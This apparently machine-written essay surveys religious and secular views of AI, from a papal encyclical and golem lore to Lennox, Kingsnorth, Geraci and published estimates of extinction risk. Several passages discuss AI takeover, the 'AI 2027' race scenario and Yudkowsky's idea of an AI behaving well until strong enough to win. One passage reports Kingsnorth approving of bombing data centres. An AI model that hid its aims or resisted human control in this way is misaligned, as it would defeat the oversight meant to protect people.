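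In paragraph 107, Leo argues that alignment is not enough if only a few people decide which values the machines will follow. This is the encyclical's strongest point about powerful AI, and it doesn't depend on belief in God. Kokotajlo, who argues on secular grounds, has the same fear about the few people who would command an obedient superintelligence.

Leo is especially concerned about private companies. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a report by the American bishops' conference (USCCB), lists the concentration of technological power in a handful of corporations among his main subjects. But giving a government that power instead wouldn't meet his objection if the government was also a small group that nobody could remove.

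Catholic social teaching includes the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that larger bodies should leave decisions to the smallest group that can make them well, and should help that group instead of replacing it. The principle would work for a school's teaching software, since parents and teachers could choose what it says about history. It gives less guidance on a model that could help someone design a virus, because one town's bad decision could kill people everywhere.

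In paragraph 110, Leo also calls for "disarming" AI. The meaning is fairly clear for weapons, since he condemns the use of AI in warfare and opposes leaving lethal decisions to machines. But the USCCB also connects the call with damage to human relationships and critical thinking, and at the launch Leo said that when technology weakens people's critical sense, "peace itself is at risk". It is hard to see how inspectors, who can count missiles, would measure whether a chatbot makes its users gullible.

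His position on weapons faces a difficult objection. If an autonomous drone mistakenly killed half as many civilians as frightened young soldiers do, anyone who counted only deaths would choose the drone. Church teaching holds that the decision to kill requires moral judgement, which a machine doesn't have, and that a person must answer for it. A secular reader could accept this, or could point to the soldiers in Petrograd in 1917 who refused to go on shooting. Even if the drone made fewer mistakes in battle, it might be more dangerous in the hands of a government that turned it on its own citizens, because it wouldn't refuse.

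### Work among the machines

Leo deals with robots most directly when he writes about work. In paragraph 155, he describes people left "surrounded by the machines" that have replaced them. In paragraph 163, he says that society cannot rely on the market alone "in the age of AI and robotics". He also writes that "the pursuit of greater profits cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs", a passage that The Atlantic highlighted, according to Semafor.

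Defenders of markets can reply that farmers who bought tractors systematically sacrificed jobs for profit, and that a government strictly following Leo's sentence would have stopped them. A rule against replacing workers would also limit the supply of the cheap goods that people without jobs would need most.

The reply is convincing only while displaced workers can find other work. Earlier Catholic teaching explains why full automation would be different. In *Centesimus Annus* (1991), John Paul II called the free market "the most efficient instrument for utilizing resources and effectively responding to needs", but he added that this holds only for needs backed by money and for resources that fetch a satisfactory price. If robots could do every job for $5,000 a year, many people would have nothing to sell at such a price and so couldn't pay for what they need. The market could then work as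 economists expect and still not feed them. Paragraph 163 is therefore less hostile to markets than it may seem, though Leo still has to answer Albrecht's worry that heavy taxes on machine owners would discourage investment.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI* that Leo never properly asks whether wage labour should remain the centre of society once technology could free people from it. Leo clearly thinks it should, but Haggstrom finds his reasons superficial, "despite all the talk about human dignity".

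If people have dignity because God made them in his image, a person without a job has as much of it as anyone else. John Paul II wrote in 1981 that work exists for people and not people for work. An unemployed person must therefore lose something other than dignity, perhaps the chance to contribute. But people can also contribute without an employer, by raising children or running a choir.

Paid work gives people bargaining power that an unpaid activity such as singing in a choir doesn't, and Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose that power. This is a better reason for Leo to defend wage labour than dignity is. It also suggests he could stop defending it once people had another source of income and influence that their rulers couldn't take away.

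### Bodies, limits and posthumanism

Leo writes in paragraph 99 that AI has no body and no experience. He means more by a body than a robot's limbs and sensors. The legal scholar Anna Su (2026), in *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, summarises his view of human beings as embodied, relational, emotional and having a conscience, and says people can't have these traits without being vulnerable. A humanoid robot's sensors can detect that its knee is overheating, but the robot didn't grow up, has no mother and isn't afraid of dying.

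Leo took much of this from *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican document published under Francis. Alexander Filipović, in a work also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes it as a doctrinal note from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education that brings together what popes and officials had already said about AI. The note argues that AI's abilities are "only a fraction of the broader possibilities of the human mind" (quoted in LaPresse's *Holy See*, 2025) and that AI cannot replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships.

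Even if all this is true, it offers workers little protection. Forklifts have only a fraction of a porter's physical abilities, but they still replaced many porters. Searle's reply to Joy had the same weakness.

The emphasis on vulnerability also explains why Leo criticizes transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their natural limits, and posthumanism, which in its strongest form is the hope that something will replace human beings. He objects to treating human limits as defects. Joy had a similar worry about Kurzweil's hope of moving minds into machines. Without limits, some good things would disappear, including courage, since a person who couldn't be hurt would have no use for it.

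But cancer is also a limit, and the Church runs thousands of hospitals. Leo qualifies his opposition and doesn't reject medicine, but it is hard to say where healing ends. A drug that gave everyone another 10 healthy years would seem to count as medicine. Leo's kind of objection would be stronger if the drug gave them another 500, though no particular number of years marks the change.

### The silence on superintelligence

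Levin was surprised to find no explicit mention of AGI or catastrophic risk in the encyclical, because *Antiqua et Nova* had covered both only 16 months earlier. *Antiqua et Nova* mentions the idea that AGI might surpass human intellectual abilities. Its section on war notes that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" to entire regions or to humanity itself, and says this danger demands serious attention. It also connects the danger to the Church's long-standing teaching about weapons whose destructive power nobody can control.

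The passages Leo left out acknowledge the danger only briefly and don't explain how a takeover might happen. The omission still matters, because an encyclical has far more readers and authority than a doctrinal note. Haggstrom would forgive the encyclical's treatment of work, which he considers weak, for the sake of an alliance against big technology companies, but he thinks its failure to discuss misaligned superintelligence is a worse flaw.

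Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* calls the result disappointing. Leo writes that new technologies need "a new spiritual, ethical and political framework", but Transformer complains that he doesn't provide one for AGI. It quotes a warning from Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI, that superintelligence must not go ahead "without sufficient oversight". Benanti also signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. People close to the Vatican had raised the subject by the time Leo signed his letter.

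Others approve of Leo's restraint. Despite its headline, UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) calls the encyclical "extremely sensible". It borrows the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", which describes dire warnings that serve as publicity. When an AI executive warns that his product will put everyone out of work, he is also telling investors how powerful it is. Transformer implies the opposite, that the head of an AI company would rather receive an encyclical about water consumption and data than one with dire warnings.

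Both suspicions are reasonable, but neither shows whether superintelligence is dangerous. An executive can exaggerate a real danger, and some people who warn about an AI takeover want his company closed.

Leo chose to present the encyclical alongside Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Catholic Herald (2026) reports that Olah said people in his industry respond to incentives such as pride, ambition and the need to stay commercially viable. He therefore wanted outside critics who are "willing to say hard things, and insist on safety". Leo says hard things about ownership and profit, but he does not discuss the danger that outsiders would find hardest to judge without the industry's help.

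In the encyclical, Leo also warns against "unfounded fears", but he doesn't say that the fear of an AI takeover is one of them. He could have warned of a takeover without any new doctrine, because if it is wrong for a few unelected people to choose the values that everyone must live under, it would be at least as wrong for machines to choose them.

The omission matters because remedies for concentrated power can make other dangers worse. To reduce the power of a few companies, a government might require them to publish their most powerful models for anyone to run and modify. That would make it harder for a small group to rule, but nobody could then recall a model that turned out to be misaligned, or stop a terrorist from removing its safeguards. Someone who took advice only from the encyclical would see the benefit more clearly than the risk. A better remedy for both problems might be to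 keep dangerous models under tight security but give courts, legislatures and outside inspectors real power over the companies that hold them.

### The golem

Jewish writers have a much older tradition about artificial servants. In the Talmud, the scholar Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to him, gets no answer, realises that a colleague has made him, and tells him to return to dust. In the early 18th century, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi considered whether such a creature, later called a golem, could count as one of the ten men needed for public prayer. He decided it could not, since Zeira would hardly have destroyed the creature if it could have served that purpose. He also reasoned that Zeira had not committed murder, because the creature had not formed in a mother's womb.

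Any chatbot would now pass Zeira's test, so people who deny that machines can be persons need another reason, such as Ashkenazi's point about birth or Leo's about bodies and experience. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism, one of the religion's main branches, approved a ruling by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on autonomous machines. He concluded that people remain responsible for what their machines do, which is a useful rule whether or not a machine is a person.

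Later golem stories are about control. In a version Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem grows bigger every day, and its owner can stop it only by rubbing out a letter on its forehead. One owner lets his golem grow until he can no longer reach the letter. He orders it to take off his boots and rubs out the letter when it bends down, but the clay falls on him and kills him.

This golem never rebels, and it bends down when its owner tells it to. The owner gets into trouble because he keeps a useful servant running until he can no longer stop it safely. The people in *AI 2027* make the same mistake. When Israel's Weizmann Institute named a new computer Golem in 1965, Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, told it and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

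### Protestants, Buddhists and a common statement

Some American Protestants have addressed superhuman AI more directly than Leo. In 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, issued *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. The signatories expect AI to "far surpass many human abilities", but they say they do not fear the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan. They also reject a life of pure leisure, even if machines made everyone rich enough to afford it, so they would dislike Musk's universal high income even as he promised it.

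Two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, were more worried when they wrote to President Trump in May 2025. They supported AI that helps to cure diseases, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. They addressed takeover more clearly than the encyclical does, though they have much less authority than a pope.

The World Council of Churches, which includes many Protestant and most Orthodox churches, has concentrated on weapons. It supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons and published a guide for churches on the subject in 2021.

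The broadest agreement between religions is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which a Vatican academy launched in 2020 with partners including Microsoft and IBM. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it in 2023, and Buddhist and other Eastern religious leaders in Hiroshima in 2024. Its signatories call for AI that is transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. Technology companies could sign it too, partly because it contains no instructions for them on mass unemployment or superintelligence.

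Some religious leaders have welcomed robots. In 2019 Kodaiji, a 400-year-old Buddhist temple in Kyoto, began using an android called Mindar to preach. It represents Kannon, a figure associated with compassion. Tensho Goto, a priest at the temple, was pleased that it would never die and could keep improving. Leo would presumably think a preacher that can't die lacks something it needs to talk to people who will. Kodaiji doesn't represent all Buddhists, but its example shows that some religious people don't fear machines in human roles.

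### Which claims depend on faith?

The Southern Baptists' reassurance depends entirely on faith, and it offers limited comfort even to believers. A believer could trust God's plan completely and still expect a catastrophe, because Christians hold that the plan survived the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third of Europe.

Leo's claims about ownership, work and weapons depend much less on religious belief. A nonbeliever can check whether a few companies control the leading AI models, whether wages would survive full automation, and whether a machine can refuse an order. Even the claim that all people have equal worth has a secular version, in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in discussions around the declaration, liked to recall that people with opposed beliefs could agree on the list of rights as long as nobody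 asked them why.

Superintelligence would make it harder to avoid asking why people matter. If they matter because they can reason, a machine that reasoned far better might seem to matter more. Believers can reply that people matter because God made them in his image, regardless of how clever they are. A secular reader could say that people matter because they can feel joy and pain, which would also cover babies and people with advanced dementia. But she would then have to find out whether any machine can feel, and couldn't simply take Leo's word that none does.

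## Why do some writers see prophecy in AI and robots, and are secular scenarios different?

Some Christian writers see prophecy in AI because of the Book of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament. It describes an image that speaks and has people killed if they won't worship it, and a mark without which nobody can buy or sell. Secular writers also foresee a sudden end to the present order, and scholars of religion have noticed that some secular stories closely resemble the older religious ones. The resemblance helps explain why people find these stories gripping, but it doesn't make them false. Many of the secular stories include dates and quantities, so events can prove them wrong.

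### John Lennox and the talking image

John Lennox, an emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford and a prominent defender of Christianity, published *2084* in 2020 and expanded it in 2024. The first edition has a chapter on general AI subtitled "The Future Is Dark?", which he treats as a real question. In Mind Matters' *Why Oxford's John Lennox Wrote a Book on AI Promises and Threats*, he says that a machine better than people at everything is very unlikely, because human intelligence is conscious and no scientist knows what consciousness is. He worries more about governments using today's AI to watch and control people. His argument about consciousness has the same gap as Searle's reply to Joy, since AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person before anyone had explained consciousness.

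Lennox has other reasons for calling the future dark. He expects attempts to re-engineer human beings to end in human extinction. He also thinks that people who don't believe in a creator must see themselves as mechanisms, and so can't say what would be wrong with better mechanisms replacing them. A review from the Center for Pastor Theologians, *2084 and the AI Revolution*, criticizes Lennox for often disputing that machines handle information better than people while saying too little about what else makes someone human. He will need that explanation if machines do catch up with people at handling information.

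Lennox's reading of prophecy centres on Revelation 13, in which a beast rules the world and a second beast makes an image of it and gives the image breath so that it can speak. Everyone must take a mark on the right hand or forehead. Lennox assumes that symbols stand for something real. In Mind Matters' *Do Some Passages in the Book of Revelation Seem to Talk About AI?*, he compares the mark to an implanted chip and to a bracelet that shows whether its wearer is socially acceptable, which comes from a scenario by the physicist Max Tegmark. He asks whether the breathing image might be a partial form of AGI, and answers, "We just don't know."

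*God, AI and the End of History* (2025), his 600-page book on Revelation, goes further. In a passage quoted in Muehlenberg's *Lennox On AI and the End of All Things*, Lennox says that some AI systems already have qualities people associate with gods. They don't die, they answer almost any question, and people can consult them anywhere, much as they pray. He warns that the people who control such a system could manipulate its worshippers, or that it could escape control and tell them to commit violence. He predicts that the world "will end up worshipping an intelligent machine", yet a few pages later he puts final control in the hands of a single human despot. Both predictions could come true if the despot ruled through the machine, but they call for different precautions, as the example of the president's brother showed.

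Lennox is therefore firm that Revelation foretells a real worldwide tyranny, but he ends his discussion of the chapter by saying he can't be dogmatic about the technology. Others have made him sound more certain. Tyson, in *Book Review*, says Lennox thinks the beast is something we could be making right now. OCMS's *Who Is, Who Was, and Who Is to Come*, which announced the book before it came out, says Revelation "holds the key to understanding our future".

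Revelation's rule about buying and selling is the most practical part of the prophecy. Unlike the exclusion economists fear, such a rule could leave someone with a full bank account unable to buy bread. It would not need a chip if every payment were electronic and one authority could block them all. Lennox points to Moscow's face-recognition cameras, which let passengers pay for the metro. Opposition politicians fear the cameras will help the Kremlin track them. He also cites China's social credit system. China still has no single score for every citizen, but its courts can stop people who ignore judgments from buying plane tickets.

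### What Revelation's first readers would have recognised

Lennox asks how Revelation could be "so prescient". Part of the answer may be that its author was describing Rome. On the conventional dating, he wrote around the year 95, under the emperor Domitian, for seven churches in what is now western Turkey. In about 112 Pliny the Younger, governor of a neighbouring province, told the emperor Trajan that he made suspected Christians offer incense and wine to the emperor's statue and executed those who kept saying they were Christians.

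Even the speaking image has an ancient parallel. The Greek satirist Lucian described a second-century cult leader in northern Turkey who had an assistant talk through a tube made of cranes' windpipes so that his snake god seemed to give oracles.

The number of the beast, 666, also matches the name of the Roman emperor Nero. Hebrew letters are also used as numerals, and "Neron Caesar" in Hebrew letters adds up to 666 (50 + 200 + 6 + 50 for the first word and 100 + 60 + 200 for the second). Some early manuscripts have 616 instead, which is the total without the final *n* of "Neron", a letter missing from the Latin form of the name. Nero had died in AD 68, but rumours that he would return circulated for decades.

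The Roman evidence doesn't rule out a future fulfilment. Many Christians believe that a prophecy can describe one tyrant and also a later one, and Lennox belongs to the school that reads most of Revelation as still to come. But the evidence weakens the argument that Revelation's author foresaw modern technology. If he had seen people choose between worshipping an emperor's statue and death, he didn't need to foresee surveillance cameras to describe something like them.

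In the chapter after the mark of the beast appears, 144,000 of the saved have God's name written on their foreheads, and hardly anyone takes that name for an implant. Readers who interpret the mark as a chip also need a reason from the text to treat the name as a symbol.

### Paul Kingsnorth and the Machine

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and essayist who farms in the west of Ireland, came to similar fears through radical environmentalism. Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, reports that police once arrested him after he chained himself to bridges at Twyford Down, the site of a famous road protest. He later tried Buddhism and Wicca, a modern pagan religion, before joining the Romanian Orthodox Church in 2021.

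Amelink's *Paul Kingsnorth* describes "the Machine" in Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine* (2025) as a mixture of technology, capitalism and cultural uprooting. In passages quoted in Christianity Today's *One Machine to Rule Them All*, Kingsnorth defines it as a preference for the mechanical over the natural, the planned over the organic and the centralised over the local. He thinks cultures used to rest on four Ps (people, place, prayer and the past), which the Machine replaces with four Ss (science, the self, sex and the screen). Like the historian Lewis Mumford, he traces the first machine to ancient Egypt, where slaves served as its moving parts.

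Kingsnorth dislikes it when a café makes customers scan a code to see the menu, which saves the owner some printing but excludes anyone without a smartphone. He expects AI to exclude people on a much larger scale. In the future he foresees, people "are not even cogs" because the Machine can run without them. Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same prospect in terms of incentives.

Kingsnorth set out the link with evil spirits in a 2023 essay for The Free Press. He starts from Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian media theorist who wrote in 1964 that electric technology extends the human nervous system across the world. He adds reports that AI developers feel a duty to "usher" a new intelligence into the world, and remarks such as Kurzweil's "Not yet" when asked whether God exists. He then turns to Rudolf Steiner, an Austrian mystic who predicted in 1919 that Ahriman, a cold spirit of calculation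 and matter, would soon take physical form. Kingsnorth doesn't accept Steiner's theology, but he asks what such a spirit would use for a body, and thinks the internet seems a good candidate.

Even people who have read the book closely find it hard to tell how literally Kingsnorth means this. Hoyt, in *Is AI the Anti-Christ?*, says he avoids calling the Machine the Antichrist, the great deceiver whom many Christians expect before Christ returns. Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge* says he does call it the Antichrist. Sayers (2025), in *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, asked him about it on the day of publication. Kingsnorth stood by his description of computers as a body coming to life, but said he didn't know whether the mind in it was the Antichrist, a man, something demonic or something people can create. He called it an intuition and said he wasn't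 trying to prove anything.

He advises a technological version of *askesis*, the self-denial of Christian monks, in which people decide which devices they will refuse and keep to it. He has given up smartphones and satnavs, won't scan QR codes in cafés, turns his computer off at weekends and says he will never use an AI. He says those who want to go further can take a hammer to their phones, leave the internet and form communities with others who have done the same. He admires the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods. He told Sayers that bombing data centres would be "a good idea" if they were developing superhuman AI, though he justifies destroying technology only when nobody gets hurt. He also thinks somebody would rebuild the data centres unless people first learned to see the world differently.

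### Is anything not part of the Machine?

The most common complaint is that Kingsnorth's critique is too broad. He blames the Machine on capitalism, cities and the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas, among other things. The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’* calls some of the book's grand claims too vague to be correct or incorrect. If a drive for ambition and control is a sign of the Machine, it is hard to think of anyone who is free of it. Perlot, in *Against The Machine*, asks whether the Machine covers all of modernity or only the parts Kingsnorth dislikes. The answer would determine whether his criticism applies to, for example, an insulin pump that reports to a diabetic's phone.

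Kingsnorth hasn't answered these reviewers directly, but some of his remarks partly address their objections. When Sayers listed possible starting points for the decline, from Aquinas to the car, Kingsnorth cheerfully added the pyramids and explained that he sees modernity as "a way of seeing" more than a period. In *Occasionally Asked Questions*, he writes that the crisis isn't economic, political, scientific or technological. On this view, a list of bad machines wouldn't identify the problem, because people could use the same pump with or without the attitude he fears. That answers Perlot's question fairly well, but it makes the objection in The New Atlantis harder to answer, because nobody can measure a way of seeing or say when it would have been absent.

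Wayfare's reviewer thinks Kingsnorth's remedy is far too mild for his diagnosis. If technology and progress really are the Antichrist, the reviewer argues, people should burn their computers, not just turn them off at weekends. Kingsnorth partly anticipated this objection in the 2023 essay, where he admitted that moderation would not be enough if people were helping to build their own replacement. He may also just be realistic, since even on a pilgrimage to Mount Athos, the Greek peninsula of monasteries, he was dismayed to find monks using iPhones.

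Joel Miller, who is also an Orthodox Christian, raises a more basic objection. In *Against Paul Kingsnorth's 'Against the Machine'*, published in Miller's Book Review, he denies that any malign machine exists. He argues that capitalism and individual rights grew partly out of medieval monasteries, and that people built them bit by bit to solve real problems. They also brought longer lives, less poverty and more literacy, which Kingsnorth barely mentions. And a family that wants to leave the system, teach its children at home and keep goats can do so because a liberal society lets it. That last point is strong today, but it would be weaker if one government or company controlled the machines that grew the food and guarded the land, a future that also worries the secular writers.

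### Moravec, Kurzweil and "Apocalyptic AI"

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a much happier future. Moravec expected robots to do all the work while people lived off the proceeds in what he called "comfortable tribalism". People would then copy their minds into robot bodies and later into pure software. Intelligent machines would spread across the universe and turn it into one vast computer, powerful enough to simulate the dead so accurately that they would live again. Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045, when people and machines begin to merge into a far greater intelligence.

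Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, calls the prophetic view of AI and robots "Apocalyptic AI". In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he argues that Moravec and Kurzweil took over the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, although almost all such authors reject the God of those texts. In Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and the books that followed, evolution makes the outcome certain, near and good, as God's plan does in Revelation.

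Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that both versions have two stages. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the old world. In Moravec's future, robots first provide a comfortable life on Earth, and then machines replace biological life.

The table sets the two side by side, with the "race" ending of the dated scenario *AI 2027* for comparison.

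| | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | *AI 2027*, "race" ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt present | Evil powers make good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, forgetful and mortal | Rival companies and countries neglect safety |
| Imminent break | God soon defeats evil | Machines soon overtake human minds | AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027 |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Robot bodies, then software | None |
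| New world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace and a thinking universe | Machines expand without people |
| Chosen group | The righteous, including the risen dead | People who upload their minds, and copies of the dead | Nobody |

Geraci's pattern fits Moravec and Kurzweil closely in every row. It fits the takeover scenario only in the first two rows, which would fit almost any warning, since people seldom warn of a distant or pleasant future. A story in which everyone dies lacks the consolation that apocalypses were written to give persecuted believers. *AI 2027* also has a happier ending, which comes closer to the pattern.

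Geraci's evidence that these ideas influence engineers is mixed. In his survey of robot hobbyists, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak when it was considering a law on nanotechnology. But many people at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told Geraci that they had never discussed these claims, and he accepts that the claims have no bearing on the details of robotics research. Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing, has criticised Geraci for leaving out race and colonialism, a criticism that Geraci and Robinson call powerful.

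In Japan, by contrast, some people have given robots a place in their religion without expecting them to end the world or free anyone from the body. When factories there first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often held ceremonies for them and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton built for celebrations of the new emperor's reign. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots, like everything else, have the Buddha-nature.

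Kingsnorth argues that if AI developers talk in spiritual terms, everyone else should see AI in spiritual terms. Geraci offers a simpler explanation, that developers raised in a strongly Christian culture borrow Christian plots even after they stop believing. The Japanese evidence favours Geraci's explanation, because a real spirit trying to enter the world wouldn't obviously need engineers with a Christian background. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Kingsnorth could reply that spirits appear in different forms in different places. Geraci was also writing about roboticists long before the present AI companies existed.

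### Does a familiar plot make a warning false?

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) divides the typical end-times story into six stages: a corrupt world, prophecy, suffering, mortal danger, rescue and utopia. In Thelot's reading, AI fits each stage, and the researcher who solves alignment is the rescuer. Thelot concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

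A secular warning isn't wrong just because its plot resembles a religious one. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last moment. In February 2025, astronomers gave a real asteroid, large enough to destroy a city, about a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Within days, more observations had cut that to almost nothing. The story had a prophecy, a danger and experts who might save everyone, but whether the asteroid would hit depended only on its orbit. If the later observations had raised the risk instead, ignoring them because the plot was old would have been unwise.

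The pattern does deserve some weight. Church Life Journal applies the ideas of the literary critic Frank Kermode to Kingsnorth. Kermode thought people have a deep need for endings that make sense of everything, and like to imagine themselves in a small group that survives to see the whole design. If he was right, an apocalyptic story will spread further than its evidence justifies. So a reader should give little weight to how many people believe the story or how vividly they tell it, and should look harder at each step in it.

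Agreement between opponents doesn't add much evidence either. Pinchbeck notes that Nick Land, a philosopher who wants technology to accelerate, shares Kingsnorth's picture of a being that uses people to build itself a body. But both men could have got the picture from the same old stories.

Thelot makes a stronger point by asking who would be saved. If uploading a mind costs a fortune, the chosen group in Kurzweil's future would be the rich. The question is worth asking even if the forecast is wrong, and it leads back to the problem of who owns the machines.

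### Dates that came and went

Religious predictions of the end of the world have a very poor record, and Thelot cites a list of more than 200 of them. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott announced, at 64, that she was carrying a divine child. She died that year, and an autopsy found no pregnancy. A later group, the Panacea Society, believed that one of its founders was that child, now come to Earth, and bought houses in Bedford, which it took to be the site of the Garden of Eden. Its last member died in 2012, still waiting for Christ. The American broadcaster Harold Camping predicted Judgement Day for 21 May 2011. When nothing happened, he said a spiritual judgement had taken place and moved the physical end to October. The following year he admitted he had been wrong.

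The record of failed predictions is a little less damning than it looks, because nobody would be left to note a correct prediction of the end of the world. But the prophets also made smaller claims that could have come true and didn't, such as Southcott's pregnancy. Readers of Revelation have been wrong repeatedly too. In the early 1980s, some were sure that the barcode was the mark of the beast.

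Secular forecasters have also missed plenty of dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that reliable household robots would be everywhere by 2019. Moravec thought "antisocial software" would sell badly and soon go out of production, but criminals now rent out software for blackmailing hospitals. Other forecasters have expected progress to be too slow. Geraci describes a 2008 report in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, in which most contributors thought a computer would take at least centuries to equal the human brain, a view few forecasters would defend today.

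Moravec and Kurzweil predicted computing well but did badly on machines that have to handle objects such as a dishcloth, as Moravec's own paradox should have led them to expect. In *Mind Children*, Moravec guessed that the brain does the equivalent of 10 trillion calculations a second, and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it by 2030. Graphics cards costing less than that reached this speed in 2017. Kurzweil expected a computer to beat the best chess players by 2000, and one did in 1997.

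Forecasters can rescue a failed claim just as prophets can. In 2010 Kurzweil marked his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong later marked his predictions for 2019 and found more than half of them wrong. Strangers could mark Kurzweil's predictions, which sets him apart from Camping. In 2002 he also accepted a bet from the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, with $20,000 for charity at stake, on whether a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, in which judges try to tell it from human beings in long typed conversations.

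### What would count against each kind of claim?

A dated scenario is easy to check. *AI 2027* describes factories making a million robots a month at the end of 2028, which can be compared with actual shipments. If factories are far short of that figure by then, the scenario was wrong about timing, though a slower version might still be right. Its authors have already moved their estimates later. Camping also moved his dates, but a change is reasonable if the forecaster says which measurement changed and what would change the date again.

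The general claim that a superintelligence would take over is much harder to test. Nobody has a theory that predicts what an AI will do as well as the laws of motion predict where an asteroid will go. Yudkowsky expects a dangerous AI to behave well until it is strong enough to win, so good behaviour can't reassure him much. His secular argument then starts to resemble the kind of prophecy that no event can refute. But his case would be much weaker if researchers could reliably read an AI's aims from its internal workings and kept finding no hidden ones, even in very capable systems.

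Kingsnorth offered his own test, telling Sayers to see what happens over the next five years. Either AI is a bubble and "we've all made a fuss about nothing", he said, or the world is entering uncharted territory. To his credit, he named an outcome that would embarrass him. But entering uncharted territory would do little to confirm what is distinctive in his view, because Kurzweil and Yudkowsky expect that too, without any demon.

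A little arithmetic shows what he would need. Evidence changes the odds on a claim according to the rule

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false)*

Kingsnorth's most striking example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that in 2023 wrote to a journalist that it wanted to be alive and added a purple face with devil's horns. A reader might give the demonic explanation a 1 per cent chance. But Sydney was trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which includes many stories about machines that want to be alive. If it was just as likely to write those words without a demon, the reader's estimate should stay at 1 per cent. To reach 10 per cent, the reader would need evidence 11 times as likely with a demon as without one, which Kingsnorth doesn't offer.

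Interpretations of scripture have to be judged by different evidence. Historians can show what a phrase meant in the first century, and close readers can show that an interpretation fails to account for the next chapter. Such findings can make Lennox's suggestion about a chip less plausible, but they can't rule out that God will one day allow a tyrant like the one in Revelation. The failure of a particular device can't rule it out either, because Lennox hasn't committed himself to a device or a date. His caution protects him from Camping's embarrassment, but it also means that readers can learn very little from a new surveillance system about whether he has understood the text.

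Lennox finds it odd that people take Tegmark's scenarios seriously and dismiss Revelation as fantasy. He would have a point if Tegmark's readers accepted the scenarios only on a physicist's authority. But a reader can reject a step in a scenario, for example by showing that robots can't yet repair a power station. Lennox's warning about payments can also be tested without relying on Revelation. Anyone can find out whether a government can block a critic's bank card and whether shops still have to accept cash, and a law protecting cash would help dissidents whatever Revelation means.

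Religious and secular warnings share another difficulty, which is that a warning can look false because people heeded it. In the Bible, Jonah told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days. They changed their ways, God spared them, and Jonah was furious, perhaps because he now looked like a false prophet. If governments slowed the building of superintelligence and no takeover followed, the people who had warned of one would look just as foolish. Judging them fairly would require working out whether the warning had worked or the danger had never existed.

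## How likely do optimists, sceptics and forecasters think these futures are?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely these futures are. Published figures for human extinction or loss of control range from well under 1 per cent to far above 50 per cent, partly because the people giving them are answering different questions. The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* reported in September 2026 that experts had reached no consensus. It cited an international safety report, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, which calls the likelihood and timing of losing control "unusually ambiguous".

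### Numbers from people who are worried

| Who, and when | What might happen | Condition | Time span | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark, September 2026 | People lose control | An unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots | Next few decades | "Way above 50%" |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | None stated | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | None stated | 10 years | 10% |
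| Geoffrey Hinton, December 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | None stated | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takes over | None stated | 6–12 months | "Material risk" |

Tegmark, the physicist whose scenario Lennox borrowed, told CBS News that "the probability is way above 50% that we're going to lose control" if people allow "a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots". He didn't say how likely that race is. He leads the Future of Life Institute, which runs a petition against building superintelligence, so he presumably thinks people can still prevent it.

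Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Coxon had just resigned from the company in protest. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes Hubinger's post: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that the figure is his own, not Anthropic's. He rates the risk from today's models as low.

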